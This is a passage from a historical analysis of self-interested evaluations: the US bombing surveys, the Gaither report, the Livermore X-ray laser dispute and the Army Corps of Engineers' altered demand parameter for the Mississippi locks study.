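In August 1945 President Truman asked the survey to examine "all types of air attack" against Japan. This extended its scope to the navy's aircraft carriers and led to a dispute between two advisers, Major General Orvil Anderson of the AAF and Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie of the navy. Each led a division of the survey and marked up the other's drafts. Ofstie asked whether one AAF text was "an objective report on the 5th Air Force or primarily a medium of propaganda". Nitze wrote most of the Pacific summary and revised it at least five times between January and June 1946.

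The published version contains the survey's most disputed claim, that Japan would have surrendered "certainly prior to 31 December 1945", and probably before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or any plan to invade. Nitze cited the testimony of surviving Japanese leaders. Gentile replies that this testimony conflicted and that Nitze did not discuss this. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces the claim to a plan Nitze drew up before the bombs fell, in which attacks on railways and other supply lines would force Japan to surrender by March 1946. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had rejected the plan. If this account is right, Nitze held the conclusion in some form before he interviewed anyone in Japan.

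It is less clear that he gave the AAF the credit. Gentile thinks the summary strongly implied that conventional bombing of the home islands had forced the surrender. But the summary refers to air attack "coupled as it was with blockade and previous military defeats", and McMullen notes that the survey's separate study of the surrender named the blockade and the destruction of Japan's navy and air force as the main causes. That study treated the bombing of Japan as hastening the decision.

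The Pacific directors recommended a single defence department containing the army, the navy and "a third establishment" for strategic attack and air defence. They thought that research and development might need a billion dollars a year. They also argued that larger military appropriations in the 1930s "might have made war unnecessary". The summary therefore bases its case for growth on both the success of American air power, which showed its value, and the early defeats in the Philippines and elsewhere, which showed that the country had spent too little on it.

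### What the services did with the findings

Arnold had predicted that the European findings would become "the foundation of our future national policy on the employment of air power". The AAF and its supporters used them this way in the debate over unification, the plan to put the services under one department and give airmen their own service. A Harvard law professor who had advised the AAF called the survey the most "persuasive" case yet made for "the national requirement for air power", and D'Olier agreed. In July 1947 D'Olier told Nitze that the Secretary of War had heard the survey mentioned repeatedly after the hearings, "with particular reference to our insistence upon unification". The National Security Act created the US Air Force that year.

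Airmen gained more from the phrase "third establishment" than the directors' description of it supported. The directors said that this establishment's mission would "differ considerably from that of an autonomous air force". It would be responsible for civil defence and guided missiles, and the navy would keep its carrier aircraft. McMullen himself, quoting the recommendation more than fifty years later, puts "the Air Force" in brackets after the phrase and leaves out this qualification.

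Anderson went furthest in his division's *Air Campaigns of the Pacific War*, which declared that air power had "dominated" naval and ground warfare and would be the dominant force in future wars. This extended conclusions about two defeated countries to every later enemy, which the directors of the European survey had told readers not to do. Nitze and Ofstie both objected to publication, but D'Olier, the chairman, allowed it in 1947. The published report didn't mention their objections or say that the views were those of one division, so anyone could quote it as the finding of the whole survey.

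In 1949 the Air Force and the navy fought over the defence budget in congressional hearings, and Gentile finds that both drew support from the survey. Airmen argued that strategic bombing had revolutionised war and that defence policy should be built around it, while naval officers wanted the money for what they called the first line of defence. The survey ran to over 300 volumes, so an advocate for either side could find accurate sentences to quote.

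### Whether airmen shaped the answer

Gentile argues that officers settled the survey's question and organisation before the civilians arrived, not that they falsified evidence. The survey's divisions matched the AAF's view of an enemy as a set of industries, with separate teams for aircraft, transport, equipment and utilities. Even the morale division mainly considered how morale affected Germans' work. Directors who knew little about bombing had no alternative framework to offer. In Gentile's view, a truly impartial report "was never really a possibility".

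On this account, the survey's questions were chosen to produce the result, much like the self-chosen test in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. The best evidence for this is that the AAF hired other kinds of experts after historians gave Arnold an unwelcome answer. An organisation that changes its evaluators after a bad result but keeps its request would probably have made that request whatever the result.

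McMullen defends the survey. The civilians controlled its work and reported to the Secretary of War rather than to any airman, and each service supplied advisers of similar rank. Only six of the hundreds of reports carry the chairman's official seal, and Anderson's is not one of them. His report appeared after the final summaries, so it cannot have influenced them. McMullen concedes that AAF leaders wanted the survey to help them win independence, but he argues that anyone could see bombing had mattered, so they needed only a credible outsider to confirm it. David MacIsaac, who published the first book on the survey in 1976, also judged it objective.

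McMullen's points work better against a charge of doctoring than against Gentile's argument, because independent civilians can honestly answer a question that someone else has framed. The early-surrender claim is also in the chairman's own summary, so Anderson's excesses can't account for it. But Gentile can't show that different questions would have produced a less favourable answer, and anyone rigging the survey for the AAF would hardly have publicised the 20% accuracy figure. Gentile was an army major when he wrote, and McMullen an air force pilot, which may be relevant.

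Gentile reads the report that Galbraith's own division published in 1945 as acknowledging the bombing's decisive effect on the German economy, although people remember Galbraith as the survey's great sceptic and he later criticised the bombing sharply. The documented fights over wording took place in the Pacific survey, and Nitze was central to them.

The archives are good evidence of what Arnold wanted and who objected to which draft, but they cannot show whether Congress would have created an air force without the survey. Legislators had just watched a war in which bombers flattened cities and dropped two atomic bombs, and the request for independence was older than the survey. D'Olier's letter about the hearings shows that people cited his report, or at least that he had heard they did. McMullen has the same problem connecting the survey to later air force doctrine. The two often match,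 but he admits he cannot prove that one caused the other.

The Air Force ordered no comparable survey after Korea or Vietnam. Staff officers said that Korea had mostly involved "tactical interdiction" and settled for a limited study of air support to ground troops. McMullen suspects that less decisive results made a big survey less attractive, though he admits he has not developed the argument. If he is right, the service chose which wars to evaluate as well as how to evaluate them, and Congress had reason to suspect weaker results when there was no survey.

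### The Gulf War Air Power Survey

The next full survey followed the 1991 war against Iraq. Senior airmen again expected good news and proposed three studies under the control of the Air Force's vice chief of staff. Donald Rice, the civilian Secretary of the Air Force, heard the plan on 24 July 1991 and worried about "even a hint that we cooked the books". The next day he asked Eliot Cohen, a professor of strategic studies, to run a separate inquiry. Cohen's team worked until January 1993 and wrote five volumes.

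| | Strategic Bombing Survey | Gulf War Air Power Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,150 posts | Just over 100 analysts |
| Leader | Insurance executive | Scholar of strategy who directed the research himself |
| Analysts | Mostly industrialists, financiers, economists and engineers | Mostly scholars and former officers with defence experience |
| Review | No outside committee | Committee of scholars, statesmen and retired officers from three services |
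| Access | Entered Germany and Japan and questioned their leaders | Could not enter Iraq |
| Policy advice | Recommended changes to the armed forces | Made no specific recommendations |

The later team was less independent in one respect. Its executive director was a serving air force colonel who had helped plan the campaign the team was studying, and two of its task force chiefs had flown combat missions in Vietnam. Gentile nonetheless thinks its members kept more distance from the air force, because they knew enough about war to frame their own questions. Nitze, who chaired the review committee, told them that the 1944 survey had sought independence by choosing people with no expertise in what they would study.

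Cohen's analysts also stated their uncertainties, leaving what he called an "audit trail" of footnotes and open questions. A historian on the review committee, who knew what trouble Nitze's claim about an early surrender had caused, warned them about "what if" questions. When they considered whether bombing alone would have broken the Iraqi army in Kuwait, they wrote that answers "can be no more than matters of speculation". Two of them ended a volume by arguing against the popular idea that stealth aircraft and guided bombs had revolutionised war.

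To make up for missing Iraqi evidence, the Gulf War Air Power Survey's volume on the campaign's effects used the 1940s survey as a baseline and claimed to go beyond its narrow statistics. Gentile shows that this claim misdescribed Galbraith's report for the 1940s survey, apparently by confusing it with Galbraith's later criticisms.

Advocates who wanted a bolder conclusion wrote their own accounts. In *Storm over Iraq* (1992), the air force historian Richard Hallion declared that air power was now "the dominant form of military power", generalising from a six-week war in the desert to war in general. The army had a general write its history of the same conflict, which concluded that "decisive land combat" remained the core of warfare.

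In 1944 the AAF was fighting to exist as a service, whereas in 1991 nobody doubted that the Air Force would survive. The lower stakes may explain the later survey's restraint just as well as its set-up does, and the files can't rule this out. Gentile's comparison is therefore weak evidence that independence alone prevents overreach. The minutes do show that Rice turned down a more comfortable plan, and the Air Force's chief of staff later said he hoped for a "tough, critical, and merciless account".

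### The Gaither report

Unlike the two bombing surveys, which studied wars that had ended, a committee of experts in 1957 had to evaluate a hypothetical war, using estimates of weapons the enemy had not yet built.

On 4 April 1957 President Eisenhower's National Security Council ordered several studies connected with a proposal for federal fallout shelters, including one by a panel under H. Rowan Gaither. According to the State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting*, the panel was to study "the relative value of various active and passive measures to protect the civil population" in a nuclear attack. Active measures include interceptor aircraft, and passive ones include shelters. More than ninety people took part in the study, including advisers and staff.

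Gaither briefed Eisenhower on 4 November, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By then the group's emphasis had changed. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records Gaither as saying the group had "concentrated its attention primarily on the deterrent", meaning the bombers and missiles that would strike back. He said an attack that day could destroy the American bomber force on the ground, and that half the population might become casualties in a war.

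The panel was asked to look beyond shelters, but it chose which subject to treat as most important. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, its report, which Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production printed in 1976, describes the assignment in two parts. While carrying out the first, the panel "was also asked to study the deterrent value of our retaliatory forces", along with the economic and political effects of changing defence policy. The panel ranked the striking force above the protection of civilians, which was the original question.

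The Gaither report recommended that the bomber force be dispersed, react faster, and have more warning and better protection. It also recommended more kinds of missile, with intermediate-range ones at overseas bases from 1959 until the longer-range ones were ready. For defence at home, it called for stronger air defences, defences against missiles, research on blast shelters and a national programme of fallout shelters. John McCloy, a banker on the panel, told Eisenhower that shelters would cost about $100 for each life they might save. McCloy acknowledged that the proposals as a whole would raise spending, and said he saw no room for a tax cut. Eisenhower had asked Congress for $38 billion for defence in its last session and received less than $36 billion.

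Most of the case rested on a comparison with the Soviet Union. The panel estimated that Soviet spending on arms and heavy industry, at about $57 billion a year, roughly equalled the American total. It wrote that if Soviet military spending kept growing as it had in the 1950s "and ours remains constant", the Soviet figure might be double the American one after a decade. That projection depends heavily on American spending staying constant. Starting from equality, Soviet spending would have to grow by about 7% a year to double in ten years. If American spending grew at half that rate, the Soviet total would end up about 40% larger, not 100%. The panel stated its assumption openly, and no document suggests that it chose the assumption to get that result, but a reader who remembered only "double" would have missed an important qualifier.

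### Eisenhower's answer and the missing missiles

Eisenhower agreed that the bombers should disperse and that their fuel and weapons needed protection, and he thought defence spending would have to rise above $38 billion. But he told the panel that American forces were probably stronger than it had suggested. Bases around the edge of the Soviet Union could threaten it from many directions, he said, and aircraft would still do most of the damage for the next five years. He put shelters "rather low in the list of priorities". He also complained that democracies seemed to accept such burdens only in a crisis, and said "government by crisis" was not the right process.

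The panel presented its short written report to the National Security Council on 7 November. Its staff had also prepared 500 pages of background studies, which reached the Council a month later. Officials could use these studies to check the report's conclusions, but according to the State Department note, the panel never officially adopted them.

In the foreword to the 1976 edition, the Joint Committee on Defense Production says that the Eisenhower administration did not endorse or carry out the recommendations, apart from a slight rise in defence spending. John F. Kennedy campaigned for the presidency partly on a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. His administration later admitted that the gap had never existed, and that the Soviet Union had probably had fewer than a dozen operational intercontinental missiles at the time of the report. The administration still obtained money for many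 of the strategic programmes the panel had wanted to enlarge, but Congress would not pay for large numbers of shelters.

The low missile count does not refute everything Gaither said. He had told Eisenhower that the bombers would be highly vulnerable to Soviet missiles *by 1959*, so the warning was discredited only when the gap failed to open later. The report described a threat that "may become critical in 1959 or early 1960", and the campaign slogan presented that possibility as fact. The panel had taken its estimates of Soviet strength from the intelligence agencies, so it does not deserve all the blame for the error. Some of its advice, such as spreading bombers over more airfields, would have been sensible even against a much smaller threat.

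The 1976 foreword also deserves some suspicion, because the committee that published it was itself using an evaluation to argue about budgets, in this case for caution. The committee was reviewing new proposals for strategic weapons and civil defence, and it presented the old report as a lesson in how alarming projections go wrong.

Nobody blocked the cautious reading of the report in 1957, because President Eisenhower himself held it. The more alarming reading spread in other ways, including a press leak. When the National Security Council later discussed whether to release the report, most of the recommendations had, according to the record, already appeared in a *Washington Post* story, although the document stayed top secret until 1973. Historians can use the files to reconstruct, almost sentence by sentence, who said what to Eisenhower, but not to separate the report's influence on Kennedy's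 missile programme from that of Sputnik.

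## Two disputes brought by insiders over the X-ray laser and the Mississippi locks

Historians waited decades for the papers behind the bombing surveys and the Gaither report. Two later disputes left a record much sooner because insiders complained, though both complaints turned out to be more complicated than they first sounded. In 1987 a manager at an American nuclear weapons laboratory said that colleagues had oversold an X-ray laser to the White House. In 2000 an economist in the Army Corps of Engineers accused his commanders of altering a study to justify longer locks on the Mississippi.

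### The letter to Keyworth

The X-ray laser was a proposed weapon that would turn part of a nuclear explosion's energy into beams that could destroy missiles in flight. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed it for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that President Reagan launched in the 1980s. They used computer models to predict what their instruments would record in an underground nuclear test. If the readings came close to the predictions, they concluded that they understood the physics.

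Edward Teller, a Livermore physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, on 22 December 1983. He said that three factors measured in a test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who managed nuclear design at Livermore, objected to both statements. Six days later he drafted a letter that replaced Teller's phrase with "solid qualitative agreement". He also wanted to tell Keyworth that many physics questions remained open and that nobody had established a military use for the laser.

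The main public account of the dispute is *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress. GAO's investigators found that "quantitative" roughly meant close to the predictions and "qualitative" meant less close, but nobody at Livermore could agree on a number that separated the two. Teller and Woodruff could therefore describe the same readings differently without either of them misreporting the results. "Engineering" was also ambiguous. Teller told GAO that, as a theoretical physicist, he thought the basic scientific question was whether an X-ray laser could work at all, and that the test had answered it. Woodruff thought the laboratory needed further experiments before it could even judge whether a weapon was feasible. George Miller, who later took over Woodruff's job, agreed and said in 1988 that the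 laser still wasn't ready for engineering.

Keyworth never received Woodruff's letter. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that Woodruff not send it. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who had been briefed on the programme and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". This is a reasonable defence in Keyworth's case, but it doesn't apply to the two recipients of Teller's next letters, who knew less physics.

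### The desk-sized weapon

By 1984 Livermore had two designs for an X-ray laser. The older one, Excalibur, had a set target for brightness, the power a beam delivers into a given angle. Super-Excalibur was a newer idea for a far brighter beam. Researchers had begun experiments on some of its possible components but had not yet tried the concept in a nuclear test.

On 28 December 1984 Teller described both designs to Robert McFarlane, the president's national security adviser, and to Paul Nitze, an arms control negotiator who had written most of the bombing survey's Pacific summary nearly forty years earlier. He told Nitze that one laser module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles flew into its field of view. He told McFarlane that Super-Excalibur might be achieved "in principle", with moderate support and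 considerable luck.

Woodruff thought Teller's letters made the laser sound almost real when it was, at best, a paper weapon. In a reply to Nitze dated 31 January 1985, he wrote that the laboratory had neither the data nor the understanding to put numbers on Teller's claim. He described the chance that anyone would ever build a weapon like the one Teller described as "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel preferred that Woodruff not send this letter either. He pointed out that Teller's letters contained many qualifiers and that nothing in them broke the laws of physics.

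Batzel was right that Teller used qualifiers, including "might", "potentially", "in principle" and "considerable luck", so Teller did not quite turn a possibility into a forecast. But a reader who isn't a physicist can't tell from "in principle" whether a device is five years away or fifty, and the picture of a desk is easier to remember than the qualifiers around it. In February 1986 a congressional committee asked Batzel whether any quantitative data supported the claim. He testified that there were "no data at this stage of the game which would support that". He later told GAO that no data refuted it either, but the same is true of most weapons that haven't been built.

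Batzel gave a different reason for holding back the second letter, which contained the more cautious science. He objected to its budget estimate. Woodruff had written that at current funding Livermore would not reach even Excalibur's brightness before the end of the century, but that with about $150 million a year for several years it could do so in the foreseeable future. A complete weapon would take more years and several billion dollars. Batzel said he had no quarrel with the technical comments, but requests for money had to go through the Department of Energy, which owned the laboratory's contract, and not through Nitze.

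### What Woodruff himself had told officials

GAO found that most of the claims Woodruff challenged closely matched what he and other Livermore managers had themselves been telling officials.

In a memorandum of 13 January 1984, about two weeks after drafting his correction, Woodruff told Keyworth and others that two of Teller's three factors were in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions" and that the third was in qualitative agreement. The quoted wording is, if anything, stronger than Teller's "essentially". But Woodruff added that more data were needed to determine whether a weapon was feasible, a point Teller had left out when he talked of engineering.

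Livermore's managers had also given dates for Excalibur in 1982, 1983 and 1984 that broadly agreed with Teller's, assuming budgets that never arrived. Shortly after Teller's letters, they began to mention Super-Excalibur's much higher brightness in briefings. Woodruff criticised the optimism but at times contributed to it. In February 1985 he included the higher brightness in a presentation to a group of senators and sent the Department of Energy a letter about the concept. In an earlier version of the letter, which he circulated only within the laboratory, he had warned that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept".

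GAO does not match two of Teller's claims to any official document. It cites none that called the laser ready for engineering. It also did not check the claim about the desk-sized weapon, which Batzel could not support with data, against the laboratory's files. GAO reasoned that this claim concerned a possible use of something that was still mostly theory.

GAO also asked Livermore scientists who knew the programme whether the challenged statements were accurate, and their answers differed. Most of those who gave an opinion thought it conceivable, or at least not impossible, that the laboratory could reach Super-Excalibur's brightness as soon as Teller had suggested. Their answers are weak support for a weapon, but they make it hard to argue that Teller had departed from a settled expert view.

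Woodruff put his case to some of the people who had heard the optimistic version. He met briefly with Keyworth in February 1984 and spent about two hours with Nitze a year later, going through Teller's letter in detail. He never reached McFarlane, because he had concluded that Batzel would not want a letter to McFarlane sent either. He also could not get a meeting with William Casey, the director of the CIA, whom Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had briefed in April 1985. Wood's figures for the laser's energy and efficiency came from test results that Livermore later found to be wrong and corrected that summer, so this was probably an honest error at the time of the briefing.

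### Money and the Soviet laser

Teller's letters to McFarlane and Nitze were about a programme that its backers wanted to expand, but the public record does not connect them to a particular budget decision. The programme's total budget was secret, though GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) reports two additions to it. In fiscal year 1986 Livermore received $20 million in Defense Department money for the X-ray laser, and the department proposed to transfer another $62 million to the three weapons laboratories, most of it for Livermore.

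Officials justified the faster pace mainly by pointing to the Soviet Union. If Soviet scientists could build such a laser, it would threaten American satellites and any defences in space, so the planners of the missile shield needed to know whether it was possible. The Department of Energy said that the only way to assess Soviet work was to do the same research. This argument needed no evidence about what the Soviets were doing, and either result of an American test could justify another test. A success would suggest that the Soviets could succeed too, while a failure would leave open the possibility that they had found a better method. The argument is a fair one for research, because a government planning a multi-billion-dollar defence has good reason to find out what could defeat it, but it is much weaker as an argument for the weapon.

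In the same 1986 report, GAO described the work as research with many unresolved issues. The laser pulse had interfered with the instruments that measured it, which made some calculations of its power inaccurate. Livermore presented results to the missile defence office in June 1985 and returned in July with revised data. The reviewers the press had portrayed as critics mostly supported the programme, but they wanted its managers to deal with the problems they had found.

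The United States never built the weapon. It carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992, and without nuclear tests nobody could develop a laser powered by a nuclear explosion.

### Longer locks on the Mississippi

The Army Corps of Engineers builds and runs most of the locks and dams on American rivers. It also studies whether new projects are worth their cost and reports the results to Congress, so it has a stake in what it finds. According to CBS News, the Corps had a $4 billion budget for river navigation and flood control in 2000, and its study of the upper Mississippi had cost $54 million.

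The Corps began the study in 1993 to find out whether it should build longer locks on the upper Mississippi. Many of the locks there are about half as long as a full string of barges, so crews must split the string and take it through in two parts, and queues form at harvest time. Donald Sweeney, an economist who had spent 22 years at the Corps, led the economic work until June 1998. According to Big River's *Army Corps Articles*, his group found that large improvements, such as doubling a lock's length, would not justify the cost of construction.

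That finding depended heavily on how many farmers would stop using barges if queues made them more expensive. Sweeney's group estimated this with a spreadsheet model called ESSENCE. National Research Council's *Inland Navigation System Planning* (2001), an outside review of the study, gives the central equation:

Q = Q₀ × [(R − y) / (R − W)]^N

Q is the barge tonnage when the barge rate is y. W is the barge rate in the starting year, and Q₀ is what the barge tonnage would be if the rate stayed at W. R is the rate for the next best transport, usually rail. N, the disputed number, sets how quickly shippers leave as barges become more expensive. When the barge rate has risen halfway from W to R, half of Q₀ remains if N is 1, but only a quarter if N is 2.

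Corps economists had first argued for an N of 2, using geometry. Farmers for whom it is worth trucking grain to a river port occupy a circle around it. The circle's radius shrinks in proportion as barges become more expensive, and its area shrinks with the square of the radius. The reviewers liked the reasoning but not its assumptions. For example, circles around neighbouring ports overlap, which implies a lower N.

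### How N changes the benefit

An invented example shows how much can depend on N. Suppose that rail costs $20 a ton and barges cost $10, and that 10 million tons a year would go by barge at that rate. The old locks can pass 8 million tons without a queue, and each further million tons adds $5 a ton in delays. As the queue raises the barge rate, some shippers switch to rail, which shortens the queue, and traffic settles where the two effects balance. Longer locks would remove the delay and bring the rate back to $10. The yearly benefit to shippers is the area under the demand curve between the two rates:

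B = Q₀ × (R − W)/(N + 1) × {1 − [(R − y)/(R − W)]^(N + 1)}

| N | Tonnage with the old locks | Barge rate with the old locks | Yearly benefit of longer locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.19 million | $10.95 | $8.6 million |
| 1.5 | 8.24 million | $11.21 | $11.0 million |
| 1.2 | 8.29 million | $11.45 | $13.2 million |
| 1 | 8.33 million | $11.67 | $15.3 million |

If the longer locks cost $12 million a year, they are a bad investment when N is 1.5 and a good one when N is 1.2. Lowering N from 1.5 to 1.2 raises the benefit by a fifth, even with the same construction cost, traffic forecast and arithmetic. A lower N means that shippers value barges more highly. It also means that fewer shippers stop using barges, so the queues that longer locks would remove are worse.

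The Corps' older method had assumed that every barge shipper would pay up to the full price of the alternative, which amounts to setting N to zero. In this example, no shipper would leave until the barge rate reached $20, and the locks would appear to be worth $100 million a year. The National Research Council therefore praised the Corps for trying to model differences between shippers, though it thought the Corps had assumed those differences rather than measured them.

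### From 1.5 to 1.2

In August 1998 the Corps asked a panel of experts about N for grain, and they put it between 1 and 2. The economists used the midpoint, 1.5. Colonel James Mudd, who commanded the district responsible for the study, thought this was a poor way to choose such an important number, and in June 1999 the study's figure changed to 1.2.

The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Army Corps of Engineers* (2002), the printed record of a March 2001 hearing, shows how the Corps set N. The experts had said that farmers near the river depend on it more than distant ones. The Corps therefore gave eastern Iowa, beside the Mississippi, an N of 1, central Iowa 1.5 and western Iowa 2. It weighted these values by how much of each region's corn went to the river, according to a 1994 survey. It then applied the weighted average, 1.2, to grain from all five states in the study.

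Sweeney objected in an email that month that the method ignored the buyers at the other end of the river, who also affect demand for barges. He also objected that it treated all ports alike, although a few large ones with railway connections drew much of their grain from far away and probably needed a higher N. His last objection was that putting an average N into a curved equation doesn't give the average of the curves. That is correct, but the error is small and slightly *understates* the benefit of longer locks. If four-fifths of shippers have an N of 1 and one-fifth have an N of 2, 45% of the traffic remains when the barge rate has risen halfway to the rail rate. Using the average N of 1.2 gives 43.5%. Basing a fifty-year forecast on one state's survey was a more serious weakness than the averaging.

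Most of the evidence that Mudd chose an input for its result dates from before June 1999. PEER's *Response to the Testimony of James V. Mudd* (2001) collects it. PEER, which represents public employees, was Sweeney's legal representative and therefore not neutral, but its response quotes documents and gives page numbers from the Army's later investigation. In October 1998 Mudd wrote a memo telling economists to develop the case for a recommendation that included "near-term improvements", and adding that it was better to err on the large side than to build too little. He later told the *Washington Post* that he couldn't remember writing it. At a meeting on 5 May 1999 somebody asked him which N would justify large-scale construction, and he answered 1.25, slightly above the value adopted the next month. Mudd said this was a joke, but he also testified that he had based the figure on model results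 he had been seeing since the previous autumn.

The same documents show that the economists' advice did not change the study. In August 1998 Sweeney and a colleague, Richard Manguno, told management that the long-term plan might be sensitive to the shape of the demand curves, and asked for more work on them. Members of the study team and industry experts were still asking for this in May 1999. Mudd wrote to his general that there had been talk of two or three more months of model building, and added, "I've killed that idea." In July the general relieved the economics panel of its duties. Unlike Woodruff, the economists warned the officers in charge repeatedly and in writing. But they disagreed with those same officers, and the warnings went no further until Sweeney went outside the chain of command.

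### The growth plan and the Inspector General

Sweeney took his complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles disclosures by government employees. If the office finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, it can legally require the department concerned to investigate and report back (U.S. Office of Special Counsel, 2000). On 24 February 2000 it asked the Secretary of Defense to do so within sixty days. The department asked for four extensions.

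In the same month, newspapers revealed that the Corps' military commanders wanted the agency to grow. The Los Angeles Times' *Army Corps Officials Push Growth Plan* (2000) described a "Program Growth Initiative" to increase the civil works budget by more than half. edie's *US Army Corps self-serving institutional bias is detrimental to the environment* summarised a *Washington Post* story which reported that the target was $6.2 billion by 2005 and that the commanders had drawn up the plan without telling the Corps' civilian managers. The plan is much closer to Niskanen's budget-maximising bureau than what most agencies would put in writing. It shows a motive for approving large projects, but it doesn't show that anyone changed N for that reason.

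The Army's Inspector General completed the investigation on 13 November 2000 and found that Mudd had ordered a value for N that he knew to be mathematically flawed and contrary to his economists' advice, as McLeod reported in the magazine *Big River*. Two generals had created the climate that led to the manipulation. Government Executive's *Army IG says Corps of Engineers rigged data on huge project* (2000) quotes the broader conclusion that there were "strong indications" of a bias towards large construction projects, which might extend throughout the Corps. PEER's *Pentagon Report Vindicates Corps Whistleblower* lists three reasons the investigators gave for this bias: the growth plan, the funding of the agency's work through its projects, and a habit of treating the barge industry as a customer.

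The Army held that Mudd had improperly altered the study, but the Vice Chief of Staff sent him only a letter of admonishment. He explained that he was not issuing an official reprimand because he believed Mudd had used a method that Mudd considered more appropriate and reasonable.

### The Corps' defence and the outside reviews

General Robert Flowers, who took command of the Corps in October 2000, told senators that its leaders had stepped in because the economic model wasn't working. He said critics had mistaken this for manipulation. The study was far from finished and still had several reviews to pass, and he doubted that anyone had the tools to forecast river traffic fifty years ahead. He also defended the close contact with the barge industry, which would pay half the construction costs.

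Mudd was angrier in his own statement, which the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works printed with the hearing. He blamed Sweeney for a useless model and insisted that 1.2 was, if anything, too high. He supported this with a letter from Robert Hauser, an agricultural economist at the University of Illinois. Hauser was writing about elasticity, the percentage by which traffic falls when the barge rate rises by 1%. In the ESSENCE equation, elasticity at the starting rate equals N × W/(R − W), so it can be well above N when barges are only slightly cheaper than rail. Hauser understood that the Corps was using an elasticity of about 3. In a study from the 1980s, he and two colleagues had estimated about 2.1 for the upper Mississippi and 1.1 for the Illinois River. If those estimates still held, the Corps was exaggerating how readily shippers would leave, and so understating the benefit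 of longer locks. PEER replied that the study was old and measured short-term responses, which are a poor guide to what farmers will do over fifty years.

Even Manguno, whose evidence the press treated as support for Sweeney, had sworn that he could not say the value 1.2 fell outside the range of uncertainty. Sweeney said publicly that he would not trust a benefit figure based on 1.2, 1.5 or 2. No one had collected the data that could show which value was right, and Mudd said he had stopped the work that might have led to that data.

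The National Research Council's outside review supported neither side's number. It concluded that nobody should use the current results of ESSENCE or of the export forecasts. The study had matched tonnages from 1991 with freight rates from a single day in September 1994. Its forecasters had expected grain exports to rise between 1995 and 2000, but total corn and wheat exports fell. ESSENCE assumed that farmers could send their grain only to New Orleans, so it probably overstated the cost of congestion. Several other errors the reviewers listed also overstated the locks' value. Some of these problems dated from Sweeney's time in charge, but they do little to help the Corps' case for building.

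The reviewers advised the Corps to try cheaper ways of managing traffic before considering longer locks. The Corps restructured the study, but the National Academies found that it now proposed to use two "arbitrary" values of N, again without supporting data.

Congress authorised seven new, longer locks in the Water Resources Development Act of 2007, which it passed over President George W. Bush's veto. The criticism had been available to legislators for years by then, so it is hard to argue that a hidden parameter fooled them. Senator Christopher Bond of Missouri had told the 2001 hearing that Congress might have to decide without waiting for economists to agree. He thought the locks would help American farmers compete with Latin American countries that were improving their own waterways. The growth plan initially did less well. According to PEER, the president's budget for 2002 proposed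 cutting $600 million from the Corps, and Congress restored all but $200 million.

### Wording after a test and inputs before a result

Teller and Woodruff began arguing over how to describe the X-ray laser test after Livermore's physicists had run it. Anyone with the readings could have checked the description, and another letter could have corrected it within a week. Keyworth also had other sources, including Woodruff's memorandum. The main risk was that someone without the readings would remember the strongest phrase.

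At the Corps, the dispute was over N, an input to the benefit calculation. A legislator who checked the final benefit figure against the study would have found that they matched, because the spreadsheet would have correctly calculated the benefits from N = 1.2. To see the problem, the legislator would have had to rerun the model with other values or know that the experts' range ran from 1 to 2. A letter could not have settled what N should be, because that required months of collecting data on what shippers did.

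The evidence of overreach is stronger against the Corps than against Livermore. In a 1998 memo, Mudd asked for an economic case for construction before the economists had finished working out whether there was one, which suggests that he would have wanted the same recommendation whatever they found. The economists didn't endorse the new value. At Livermore the experts were divided, and the managers who objected to Teller's optimism had sometimes shared it. Even so, Batzel let a claim about destroying the whole Soviet land-based missile force stand without a written reply from the programme's head, and then told Congress that no data supported the claim.

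### What investigators can and cannot establish

GAO took what Livermore's managers had said as the standard and compared Teller's and Wood's statements with it, careful not to judge whether either version was correct. This method can reveal that a scientist has departed from the official position, but if everyone at a laboratory is too optimistic, their statements will match and the comparison will show no problem.

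The Department of Energy had already asked two physicists, John Foster and George Dacey, to investigate Woodruff's allegations. Foster reported that the officials who had received the presentations did not feel misled. But people misled by a presentation often feel well informed, so their answers are weak evidence. Foster had also once directed Livermore, and Dacey had been president of another weapons laboratory. Dacey concluded that Batzel had been within his rights as a manager to ask Woodruff not to put his objections in writing.

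The Army's Inspector General could question officers and establish that Mudd had ordered the change, which he had described in conflicting ways. The investigation couldn't establish the true value of N, since nobody had measured it. It also couldn't prove what Mudd believed when he gave the order, and the Vice Chief of Staff was inclined to give him the benefit of the doubt on this. The National Research Council's economists could judge the model but did not investigate anybody's conduct, so readers need one report to learn whether the Corps cheated and another to learn whether the locks were worth building.

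These reports exist only because Woodruff and Sweeney spoke up. GAO began its review after a congressman learned of the grievance that Woodruff had filed against the laboratory, and the Special Counsel acted on Sweeney's disclosure. Both men knew enough to recognise the problem and were willing to accept the consequences of saying so. Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985 and later alleged that Batzel had retaliated against him. Sweeney lost control of the economic work in 1998, and the Army eventually ordered the Corps to restore any rights and benefits he had lost. We can't tell from these cases how often economists notice a convenient parameter and say nothing, because those who stay silent leave no affidavit. The Inspector General's suspicion that bias ran throughout the Corps came from testimony that investigators collected only because one employee had complained about one study.

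Managers can also leave the record incomplete without destroying anything. Dacey conceded that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had documented his views more fully. Woodruff spent two hours going through Teller's letter with Nitze in February 1985 but left him no paper, so Nitze had Teller's view of the desk-sized weapon in writing but not Woodruff's.

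## Experiments and budget records on how scores become funding

Colonel Mudd may well have wanted longer locks on the Mississippi whatever his economists found, but nobody can check by rerunning the study with a different result. Experimenters can run a similar test on funders. They randomly choose which funders see a score, then ask all of them how much to spend. If the gap between the two groups is too large to be luck, it must come from the score.

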